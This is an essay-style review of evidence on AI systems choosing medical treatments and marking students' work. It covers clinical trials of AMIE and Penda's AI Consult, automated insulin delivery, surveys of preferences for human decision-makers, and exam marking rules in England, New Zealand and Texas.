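An exam board can ask several senior examiners to agree on a mark for a script, but doctors may reasonably disagree about how to treat a patient, because more than one treatment may be right. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lung lump with a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return for an appointment, and a later one may suit a patient whose clinic will make sure she does. A patient who wants to avoid an invasive procedure could have another kind of scan first. Just watching the lump might be best for someone with little time left to live.

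Doctors can often confirm later that a diagnosis was right, but they can rarely confirm that a treatment was the best choice. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody finds out how she would have done on a different drug. Some results take years to appear, and how good a result is depends partly on what the patient wanted.

### Four imperfect scores

Researchers often score treatment plans by giving points for each action on an expert panel's list. Goh and colleagues' panel settled its list by a Delphi process, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds until they largely agree. Graders applied the list consistently but deducted no points for wrong answers, even harmful ones. The researchers capped the points for each question to stop people from scoring highly by listing everything.

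Another method is to check how often software agrees with clinicians, but clinicians, like examiners, can be wrong. In a liver cancer study reported by ecancer, a cancer news site, patients with advanced disease tended to have worse survival when their treatment matched language models' advice more closely. The models' advice gave more weight to the size and number of tumours, while physicians prioritised liver function. Patients who had different treatments probably differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the advice was harmful, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof of quality.

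Guidelines offer a more independent standard, but Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* that experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do. The woman with diabetes and severe arthritis shows why, since the evidence favours a treatment she can't give herself.

Patients' outcomes are the most important measure of treatment choices, but they also depend on luck, living conditions and whether patients take their medication. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so a trial may need a very large number of patients to detect an improvement.

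### Google's AMIE

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and draws up care plans. In a study published in June 2026, Liévin and colleagues at Google compared it with 21 primary care doctors. Actors played the patients in 100 invented cases, each with three visits, and AMIE and one of the doctors each handled every case. Three specialists then rated each plan without knowing whether it came from AMIE or a doctor. The table shows how often the median of their three ratings was favourable.

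| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatments, AMIE | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Appropriate treatments, doctors | 66% | 62% | 71% |
| Precise enough treatments, AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Precise enough treatments, doctors | 62% | 65% | 67% |

These are large differences, especially as AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now well out of date. But the doctors typed their orders as free text, which is unusual. In a real clinic, ordering software often fills in standard doses, and pharmacists may check them. A doctor who just wrote "prescribe an antibiotic" would lose marks for precision, even if they would have picked the right drug and dose from a menu.

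The team also based the cases on British guidelines, but the doctors worked in Canada and India. The doctors could look the guidelines up but probably knew them less well than British doctors would. Every case had a definite answer, so the study left out many of the decisions that make choosing a treatment hard. But follow-up visits came only a day or two apart, which helped the doctors because they would still remember the patient.

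Neither AMIE nor the doctors did very well in a separate multiple-choice test about medicines. Even with drug information to consult, AMIE got 57.9% of the harder questions right and the doctors got 47.8%. The researchers had favoured questions that Gemini couldn't answer without that information, so these figures don't show how often a real prescription would be wrong.

AMIE had no such lead with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a version based on Gemini 2.5 Pro interviewed 100 people before their appointments at a Boston clinic and wrote treatment plans, which neither the patients nor the clinicians saw. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

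The study had only 100 patients, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the plans were equally good. The comparison favoured the clinicians because they met the patients later and could read AMIE's interview beforehand. The study left out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems.

Google DeepMind has since tested a system it calls an AI co-clinician, which made a critical error in one of 98 realistic primary care queries, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. With so few queries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. In simulated telemedicine visits, experienced doctors did better than the system, particularly at noticing warning signs and doing physical examinations.

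### Better plans, similar outcomes

The best evidence about patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. An officer has to acknowledge a red warning but may reject the advice. Because the officer makes the final decision, studies of AI Consult can show whether clinicians choose better with AI, but not whether AI would choose better alone.

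In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and followed the 9,691 enrolled patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

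After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. This adjustment could change the direction of the difference because the groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. Chance could still explain the adjusted difference, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to 1 more.

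Yet the same trial found better treatment plans in the AI group. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a plan getting a more appropriate rating were about 70% higher in that group. Officers often rejected good advice, which may be one reason patients' health didn't clearly improve. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

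The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

An earlier study at Penda raises another possibility, that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of them and found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error was about 57% without AI and 49% with it.

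The physicians judged these visits from the notes, which were longer in the AI group. They often disagreed about whether there was a treatment error at all, with a kappa of only 0.22. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one, but a difference could arise if the physicians all rated plans higher because their notes were fuller.

Patients' behaviour would also have been a poor guide to whether their treatment was appropriate. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some had wanted the medicine.

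### From GPT-4 to o1

Goh and colleagues' trial, which ended in April 2024, is still the best-known test of treatment advice from a language model. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about five written cases based on real patients. They were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources alone. The questions covered tests and follow-up as well as treatment.

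| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

Scores below half don't necessarily mean the doctors would have treated these patients badly, because an expert list may include sensible steps that a doctor wouldn't bother to write down. Doctors with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. They scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it in the main analysis, and 3.7 points higher after adjustment for length. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

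These scores were out of date by December 2024. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, had a median score of 86% on the same five cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4. Five cases can't represent medicine as a whole, but the higher score shows that GPT-4's results aren't the limit of what AI can do.

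### Harm and unnecessary care

An AI system can score well on average and still produce a few dangerous plans. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a way to score the potential harm in AI advice, including harm from leaving something out. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), that research covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, and found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. That was the worst result, and it measures potential harm rather than actual injuries. Goh and colleagues' figure of 7.5% for doctors without AI shows that human plans carry risks too, but it can't be compared with the 24.6% because the studies used different cases and methods.

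Models can differ greatly on the same case. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omitted advice on a scale of 0 to 4, with 4 the worst. In one case about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus averaged 0. A hospital therefore can't assume that one model's good results apply to another.

AI advice may also lead to too much care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. This fits with the Boston evaluators' view that the clinicians' plans were more cost-effective, though some of the extra tests might have found something important. Excess care would not lower the score on a scoring list that doesn't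 deduct points for unnecessary tests.

Clinicians often change their plans after seeing AI advice. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye specialists revised their plan in 38.2% of cases after reading AMIE's answer, and more than a third of the revised plans changed referrals or the specialists involved. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients after feedback from a language model. These figures don't establish whether the revised plans were better, worse or just more expensive.

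### Changed values and missing facts

A treatment recommendation should depend on the patient's values, not on how the case is worded. Researchers could test this with the invented case of cancer of the larynx. If they lowered the value the patient puts on life without speech from 0.9 to 0.6, the software should switch from surgery to radiotherapy. If they described the operation as having a 40% chance of death instead of a 60% chance of survival, its advice shouldn't change. The main results from AMIE and Penda don't come from tests like these, so a system could earn excellent ratings for appropriate treatment and still give the same advice to two patients with different priorities.

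Penda's AI Consult is set to show a red warning if a clinical officer hasn't recorded vital signs such as temperature and pulse, but it can't use information that nobody types in. Korom and colleagues examined 12 safety reports from their study and concluded that the software could not have helped in three of them, because the officer never entered the necessary details or the patient left before the visit was over.

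KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosing emergency patients from their records. The researchers stressed that the model used only text, while clinicians also have to interpret images, sounds and body language. One of them, Adam Rodman, doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

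### Insulin doses without a doctor

Some patients already let a machine make treatment decisions all day. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, and too much can make them lose consciousness. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A control algorithm predicts future levels, allowing for insulin that is still working, and adjusts a pump to deliver more, less or none. The next reading shows whether the prediction was right, and the algorithm adjusts the pump again. Most systems still rely on the user to enter meals, because insulin acts too slowly to deal with a large meal that wasn't entered.

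Each dose adjustment can be tiny. Suppose a woman's insulin pump delivers 1 unit an hour, and the algorithm raises this to 1.5 units because her glucose is climbing. Over the next five minutes she gets only about 0.04 extra units. If a full unit lowers her glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, that lowers it by about 0.1. An error of that size hardly matters if the next reading corrects it, but a faulty sensor could cause a long run of errors in the same direction.

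In 2019 Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of one such system in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to use either the automated system or a sensor and pump without the automation. The share of time that glucose was within the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a pump failure. In a 2022 trial in the same journal, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with a more automated system called the bionic pancreas and stayed at 7.7% with usual care.

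Several features make it easier to accept delegating insulin dosing to a machine. The goal is a glucose level that a sensor can measure, and feedback arrives within minutes. The pump can stop if glucose falls, though it can't take back insulin it has already delivered. The system sets the dose, but people choose the target, or the range of targets the system allows, and the user can switch the automation off.

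Few treatments have all these features. Tablets for high blood pressure come fairly close, since a patient can measure the result at home and change the dose, but feedback takes days or weeks. An antidepressant is harder to automate because the patient has to judge whether she feels better and whether the side effects are worth it. Removing a larynx has almost none of these features, so the success of insulin pumps doesn't support letting software choose that operation.

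Even if a trial showed much better outcomes from software, the result would depend on which outcomes the researchers counted. Agweyu and colleagues counted treatment failures within 14 days, which is sensible for an infection but would be of little help in deciding whether a cancer patient should give up her voice for a better chance of survival. Rodman co-wrote both AMIE studies and believes that clinicians must answer for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. His work and his view are consistent, because a study can show that software writes good plans without showing who should have the authority to choose one.

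## Whether it matters to students and patients that a person decides

Some defenders of human judgement think students and patients lose something when a machine decides, even if it gives the same mark as a lecturer would or chooses the same treatment as a doctor would. Many advocates of automation think people want a human only because they expect better work from one, so they should stop wanting one once software is good enough. Surveys and experiments can test part of this disagreement by measuring what people prefer and what they would give up to get it.

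### Students who would feel cheated

Besides testing AI marking, OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some of the students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One of the researchers says in the University of Cambridge's article that "many students" felt this way, but only 11 took part, so the groups are better evidence of why students object than of how many do.

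Participants described a "social contract" in which staff owe students respect, fairness and real engagement with their work. A student at Manchester Metropolitan imagined someone working hard on an essay, getting terrible feedback from AI, and feeling that the work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". A Cambridge student said hearing a lecturer talk about your work almost inspires you to try harder. Both were talking about a person responding to their work, which they also wouldn't get from a lecturer who gave only a mark.

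Yet participants struggled to tell human feedback from AI feedback when the researchers showed them examples of the same length. An advocate of automation could fairly ask what a student loses if she can't see any difference. One answer is that people care where some things come from. A woman who loved her father's birthday letters would probably be upset to learn that a company had written them, even though the words hadn't changed. A lecturer's comments on a final essay are a little like those letters, much more so than a grade from an exam board.

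Participants also tolerated variation between human markers more than variation in AI marking. Some hoped AI would remove the subjectivity of human marking, but many welcomed that subjectivity as fair and important. Their view is hard to defend to a student who misses a First because of a marker's subjectivity, since the loss would be the same if AI had caused it. A better defence of human marking is that the student can ask the lecturer what she saw in the essay and argue with her about it.

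Staff, students and the project's advisory board all agreed that AI should never determine the final mark. But some of the hostility was towards universities rather than software. Trust was already low, and staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs.

### The same advice with a different label

Research on patients' attitudes is much more extensive. In 2019 Longoni and colleagues proposed that people resist medical AI partly because of "uniqueness neglect", the belief that software can't take account of what is different about them. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early research found people about as willing to accept a doctor helped by AI as a doctor working alone, but that later experiments have had mixed results. Few people in 2019 had used software that could discuss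 the details of their lives, so Longoni's findings are mainly of historical interest.

Many of the later studies are label experiments, in which everyone reads the same text but researchers tell different groups different things about who wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. They attributed the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to AI with a doctor's supervision. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a doctor had edited them.

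People who thought AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, though just as easy to understand. The second of the two experiments also measured willingness to follow the advice, which was lower when people thought AI was involved. Adding a doctor to the AI label didn't improve the ratings. The effects were small, with a standardised difference of 0.28 for reliability in the first experiment. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the "AI" group roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

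The label also made no clear difference to whether people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Reis and colleagues found that 19.3% of the "doctor" group saved it, compared with 18.5% of the "AI" group and 22.9% of those told that both were involved.

Some of the reaction to the AI label has little to do with who decides. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points when the researchers didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it only for administration, and 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment. They also thought the doctor who used it for administration was less empathetic. That doctor still makes all the medical decisions, so the lower ratings in that case weren't an objection to losing a human decision.

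Other reactions depend more on how the doctor uses AI. Schaffernak and colleagues asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four appointments with an eye doctor. Average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, AI that suggested a diagnosis did worse only if the doctor looked at its output and the images together, rather than examining the images alone first. Participants explained that a wrong suggestion might bias the doctor, which is a sensible worry about automation bias and concerns the quality of the decision.

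### What a label experiment can show

The text is the same for everyone, so any difference in the ratings must come from what people believe about its source. But the difference doesn't show why the source matters to them.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes experiments that varied both who wrote the text and whether it was labeled as human or AI. People trusted text by a language model more than text by humans (3.85 against 3.62), but they trusted both kinds more when they were labeled as human. When both had the AI label, the model's text scored 3.78 and the human text 3.56.

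A patient who can't check medical advice has to judge it partly by its source. If she has good reason to think doctors are usually more reliable, it is reasonable, and not simply prejudice, to trust an answer more when it comes from a doctor. She will be wrong in an experiment where the answers are identical, but she has no way of knowing that they are.

Suppose a patient judges a decision by its chance of being right, and adds *h* percentage points if a person makes it. If she believes that doctors are right 85% of the time and software 80%, she will choose the doctor even if *h* is zero. If she learns that the software is right 90% of the time and still chooses the doctor, *h* must be at least 5, provided she believes the figure. An experiment that changes whether a decision is labeled as a doctor's or as software's can't separate *h* from beliefs about quality unless it tells people how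 accurate each source is.

A false label also can't give people the understanding that defenders of human judgement have in mind. An experiment that uses one can measure how much people value believing that someone has understood them, but not what being understood is worth. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, participants read answers to other people's questions, so nobody was trying to understand the participants.

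### Choosing a person over a better answer

Studies that ask people to give something up come closer to measuring *h*. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients at consultations before surgery chose between a human doctor with poorer information and AI with much better information but no doctor. On average they preferred the doctor, including in the groups whose consultations had used ChatGPT under a doctor's supervision. The study was small, and its exact scores are hard to interpret because the text and a figure caption give the two options opposite letters. Patients also had to guess how much worse the doctor's information was.

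Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments on emotional support with 6,282 participants. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that people found identical AI-written replies more supportive when they thought a human had written them. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* adds that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

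In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a series of situations, such as a father's death. Each time, they chose whether to read a reply from a human or from AI, and the reply did come from the source they chose. In three experiments, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. In the third, the researchers used better human replies, some by trained crisis responders. The AI's lead in the ratings shrank and people chose humans more often, so the quality of the reply probably matters too. The averages combine early and late choices, so they can't show whether people moved towards AI as they learned what its replies were like.

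People seem to want something different from a diagnosis than from a sympathetic reply. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reviews experiments in which people chose between versions of a medical service. In the two studies that measured how long people would wait, they would wait longest for better performance. In one of them, they would wait about 0.7 minutes for each extra 1% of accuracy. Minutes for a diagnosis aren't directly comparable with weeks for a sympathetic reply, but the contrast suggests that the value of a human depends on what people need from one. Choosing a treatment involves both estimating the odds, where accuracy matters most, and helping a frightened patient decide what she wants.

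Patients appear willing to consider AI's treatment advice but not to rely on it alone. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians* reports a survey of patients whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer rather than treating it. If AI recommended treatment, 4.5% would reject the advice outright and none would fully accept it. If it recommended continued monitoring, 2.8% would fully accept the advice. The most common response was to consider the recommendation and then consult a clinician or do their own research.

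### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.95 for medicine and physical health, and 1.51 for mental health. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 10.4% of the medical responses. Everyone in the sample had used AI and most viewed it positively, so the general public might want to delegate less.

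The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep control. But only 8.8% of the written comments explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. Some people may have taken their own control for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

Patients can't control every medical decision that affects them. When two people need the same donated kidney, somebody else has to choose between them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for such choices. Thirteen thought AI could be useful and several hoped it would be impartial, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

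One participant's greatest fear was a system without empathy, for which a person's life no longer had value. Another liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" to "not feel guilty". That would relieve the person deciding, but a patient who doesn't get the kidney might want somebody to be troubled by the decision. Guilt doesn't make a decision fairer, though. These participants were also imagining themselves as the ones choosing, and patients who had been refused a kidney might see it differently.

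### A prejudice or a real good

If the preference for humans is a prejudice, it should fade as people get used to AI. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task (0.16 points more on the five-point scale). But people who like AI are more likely to try it, so using it may not have changed their minds. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by accurately labeled AI and human replies, and suggests that attitudes could improve with familiarity.

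The preference may instead reflect a real good. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, the philosopher Kreitmair distinguishes expressing empathy from recognising another person and accepting responsibility for her. Software can produce a kind sentence about a patient's fear, but a doctor who recognises the patient also sees her as someone to whom he has obligations, and she can recognise him in return. This is close to the argument about dignity, and it would explain why people choose humans even when they prefer the AI's words, though habit could also explain that.

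Whether people keep or lose their preference for a human decision-maker wouldn't prove whether that preference is justified. People who have never had a doctor visit them at home may not miss home visits, but they could still be worse off without them. People can also hold a baseless prejudice for a lifetime.

Better evidence would come from people with long experience of both human and automated decisions. A health system could have software make treatment decisions for patients with a chronic illness for one year and a doctor make them for another, show the patients how well each had worked, and let them choose. If the results were equally good and most patients still wanted the doctor, it would be much harder to dismiss their preference as fear of the unfamiliar.

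The evidence so far suggests that much of the preference for a human decision-maker is about quality, but that quality doesn't fully explain it when people want comfort or a response to their work.

### May someone choose the machine?

Even if being judged by a person is valuable, an adult patient may reasonably give it up. In Wenger and colleagues' first three experiments, between 11% and 25% of participants chose AI most of the time. Some patients might find it easier to discuss an embarrassing problem with software, or might want an answer right away. A rule that every patient must have a human decision would impose on these patients a benefit they don't want. To choose properly, they would need to understand both options and be able to go back to a doctor.

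A student can choose whether a person or a machine comments on a practice essay. A mark that counts is different because students compete for places and jobs, so one student's choice of marker can affect another's chances. A vote wouldn't solve this, since a majority can't consent on behalf of the students who voted against. Patients waiting for the same kidney are in a similar position. In these cases an institution has to choose one method for everybody and justify it as fair and accurate.

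Whether an institution may offer only the machine depends partly on why people want a human to decide. If they want one purely as a sign of quality, the institution need only show that the software is at least as good. If they also lose something of value, it needs a reason for taking that away. A remote clinic that can't recruit a doctor has a good reason, because its patients would otherwise get no treatment. A university that replaces its markers to save money has a weaker reason, and it can't rely on consent that students gave at enrolment if their only alternative was to leave. It could spend some of the savings on time for students to discuss their essays with a lecturer.

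An institution could also let people choose between a machine's decision now and a person's later. Some people would gladly wait, but if a person's decision takes a year, a patient in pain has no real choice.

People also can't consent to AI if they don't know they are getting it. Some participants in OpRaise's focus groups suggested that universities would inspire more confidence by referring to "a specialised marking tool" instead of "AI marking". The label experiments suggest this might work. But a student who accepts the tool without realising it is AI hasn't agreed to let AI mark her work.

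## Rules and practice on AI marking

Places differ on whether software may mark students' exams. In England, a person has to judge the work. In New Zealand, software gives the first mark in a national writing test, and people re-mark the scripts closest to the pass mark. In Texas, software scores most written answers in the state tests, and people rescore about a quarter.

### England: an assessor is a person

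In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to every awarding body (the organisations that set and mark qualifications) to say that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", so software can't be one. Gateway, itself an awarding body, applies the rule to work that teachers mark for a qualification as well as to exams. Qualifications Wales, the Welsh regulator, also says awarding bodies are likely to break its conditions if they use AI as an assessor.

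A definition doesn't explain why the assessor should be a person. Ofqual (2024) cites its requirement for human judgement in marking. It also argues for caution, because bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Better software could address those risks, but it couldn't meet a requirement for human judgement.

Ofqual hasn't made clear whether it would let AI mark alone if the software became good enough. Its head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI isn't "yet ready" to be a sole marker, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, which suggests that one day it might be. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, previewed a July speech in which Bauckham criticised AI marking for its mistakes and biases,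 but also said "we must remain in charge". The latter would be a reason to keep people involved even if the software made no mistakes.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. It said its regulatory approach "remains the same" in a notice relayed in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The rule still allows a good deal of automation. Ofqual doesn't count a program as AI if it awards marks from a grid that experts fixed in advance, so a computer may score multiple-choice answers. Exam boards may also use AI to spot odd patterns in an examiner's marking. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework, provided they read all the work and decide the marks themselves. The rule doesn't cover mock exams or homework, because Ofqual regulates qualifications rather than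 everyday teaching.

It is less clear whether AI may be the primary marker, with examiners checking some of its marks. Ofqual's policy rules out AI only as the sole marker, but Williamson says at one point that using it as the primary marker would also break the rules.

### What Ofqual's working paper would accept

Williamson's paper, which Ofqual published on 14 January 2026, is more open to AI marking than the rule. Williamson says there are principled arguments for accepting AI marks, even in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards. Established methods for evaluating automated marking require evidence that the marks measure what the exam is meant to measure, are fair to different groups of students, and support the uses that universities and employers make of the results. They don't require software to understand an essay or mark it as an examiner would.

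Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post about the paper, puts more weight on what students expect. It describes exams as a social contract in which students work for years on the understanding that trained people will mark their answers and that students can challenge the result. This is a good reason not to change the marking suddenly or secretly, but a weaker reason never to change it, since an exam board could tell students about a new system before they start the course.

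Williamson finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking. She recommends collecting evidence for each qualification, which would be especially hard for GCSEs and A levels because exam boards rarely reuse questions. Schneider and colleagues, whom she cites, recommend checking marking software on the new questions in every exam, even if it did well on earlier ones. People would then have to mark a sample of answers each year before anyone could trust the software with the rest. Schneider and colleagues admit that this removes much of the benefit. Williamson expects AI marking to be more practical for now in English-language tests that repeatedly set similar tasks for similar candidates, because the same evidence can be used far more often.

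She also reports a dispute about how well anyone must be able to explain the marks. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to a double standard, because nobody can see inside a human decision-maker's head either. Maclure replies that institutions already allow for this. Courts have procedures that limit the effect of one judge's biases, and exam boards train examiners and monitor their marking. But a board could monitor software too, so Maclure's reply shows that software needs strong checks and leaves open whether it could pass them.

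As a compromise, Ferrara and Qunbar would accept marking software that is at least as accurate as people, provided that relevant, explainable features account for a significant part of its marking. There is no agreed threshold yet for what counts as significant.

Even a board with good evidence would have to decide what its examiners should do. Williamson considers five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main difficulty |
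|---|---|
| AI marks everything, and people check a sample. | If they find a bad mark that nobody can explain, the board may have to re-mark every script. |
| AI marks everything, and people review every mark. | It saves no time, and reviewers may simply accept the AI's marks. |
| AI and an examiner mark separately, and a large gap triggers a review. | The reviewer must know what kinds of mistake each tends to make. |
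| AI marks most scripts, and people mark those that the system flags. | Some students are in effect judged by slightly different criteria. |
| AI marks some skills, and people mark others. | The two marks may reward the same strength twice. |

Separate marking fits the current rules best, because an examiner still judges every script without first seeing the machine's mark. It also gives the board a record of where the two marks differ, which could later support or undermine the case for giving AI a larger role. But it doesn't reduce the number of examiners needed, so a board would have to justify the extra cost by an improvement in quality.

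The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for moving faster. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, says that human markers tire and their standards drift, and that regulators should ask whether AI can improve the whole process. It cites an unnamed project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time and passed doubtful answers to people. The result is promising but hard to judge without knowing what kind of answers the project marked.

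### New Zealand: people near the boundary

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses Automated Text Scoring for a writing test that students usually take in Year 10, at about 14 or 15. The test is one of a set of literacy and numeracy tests that students need to pass to gain the NCEA, the national school qualification, but those who fail can retake it.

The paper for the PPTA teachers' union, reported by the Otago Daily Times, says NZQA uses AI to mark reading, writing and maths tests, with agreement above 80% between AI and human markers. NZQA describes a narrower use. Its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* says the system helps to mark writing, and its official reply to an information request says the system marks "digital responses" to that test. The agreement figure matches the one given by NZQA's chief executive, who reported 80% agreement in a trial with 36,000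 students, the same rate as between human markers, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI exam-marking on way for year 10 writing tests*. The figures for the fall in human check markers come from the union paper.

In May 2025 the system marked more than 55,000 writing tests, and NZQA says experienced markers checked over a third of them, concentrating on those near the pass mark. If a marker disagreed with the software, the marker's decision stood, as the chief executive had promised in 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025). Students got their results three and a half weeks sooner, which gave those who had failed more time to prepare for the next test.

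Software was the primary marker for everyone and the sole marker for roughly 35,000 students. England's rule would forbid that. NZQA assumes that a small error matters only if it could change a pass into a fail or the reverse, so it uses people where they are most likely to change a result. This makes good sense for a pass-or-fail test, but it would work less well for A levels, which have several grade boundaries, because a large share of scripts would be close to one.

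Checking near the pass mark also can't catch the software's worst mistakes, because a script that deserves a comfortable pass but gets a very low score ends up far from the boundary, where nobody looks at it. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 2026) identified six outliers in the first of two outside reviews and recommended that NZQA investigate them. NZQA did so and has added checks that flag problem texts for possible human marking. A second NZCER review, in August 2026, covered later rounds of the test and compared scores by gender.

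NZQA says its 2025 marking process was at least as accurate as human marking, though agreement with human markers can't show that it was more accurate. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) also found the model accurate and consistent. But in its March 2026 response to ClearPoint, NZQA said it was still finalising the processes for governing the system, ten months after students had received results from it.

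In *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025), NZQA calls its use of AI a "bold step" compared with most other countries. It plans to test AI marking on some end-of-year NCEA exams. The Otago Daily Times reports that the education minister wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028 on assignments that schools have traditionally marked themselves. Success with the writing test isn't enough to justify either extension, because a student can't simply resit an end-of-year exam a couple of months later.

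### Automated scoring in American state tests

Texas introduced automated scoring of written answers in its STAAR tests in December 2023 and extended it the following spring. The state's education agency says the program isn't generative AI like ChatGPT. It was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had already marked twice. People rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those the program scores with low confidence.

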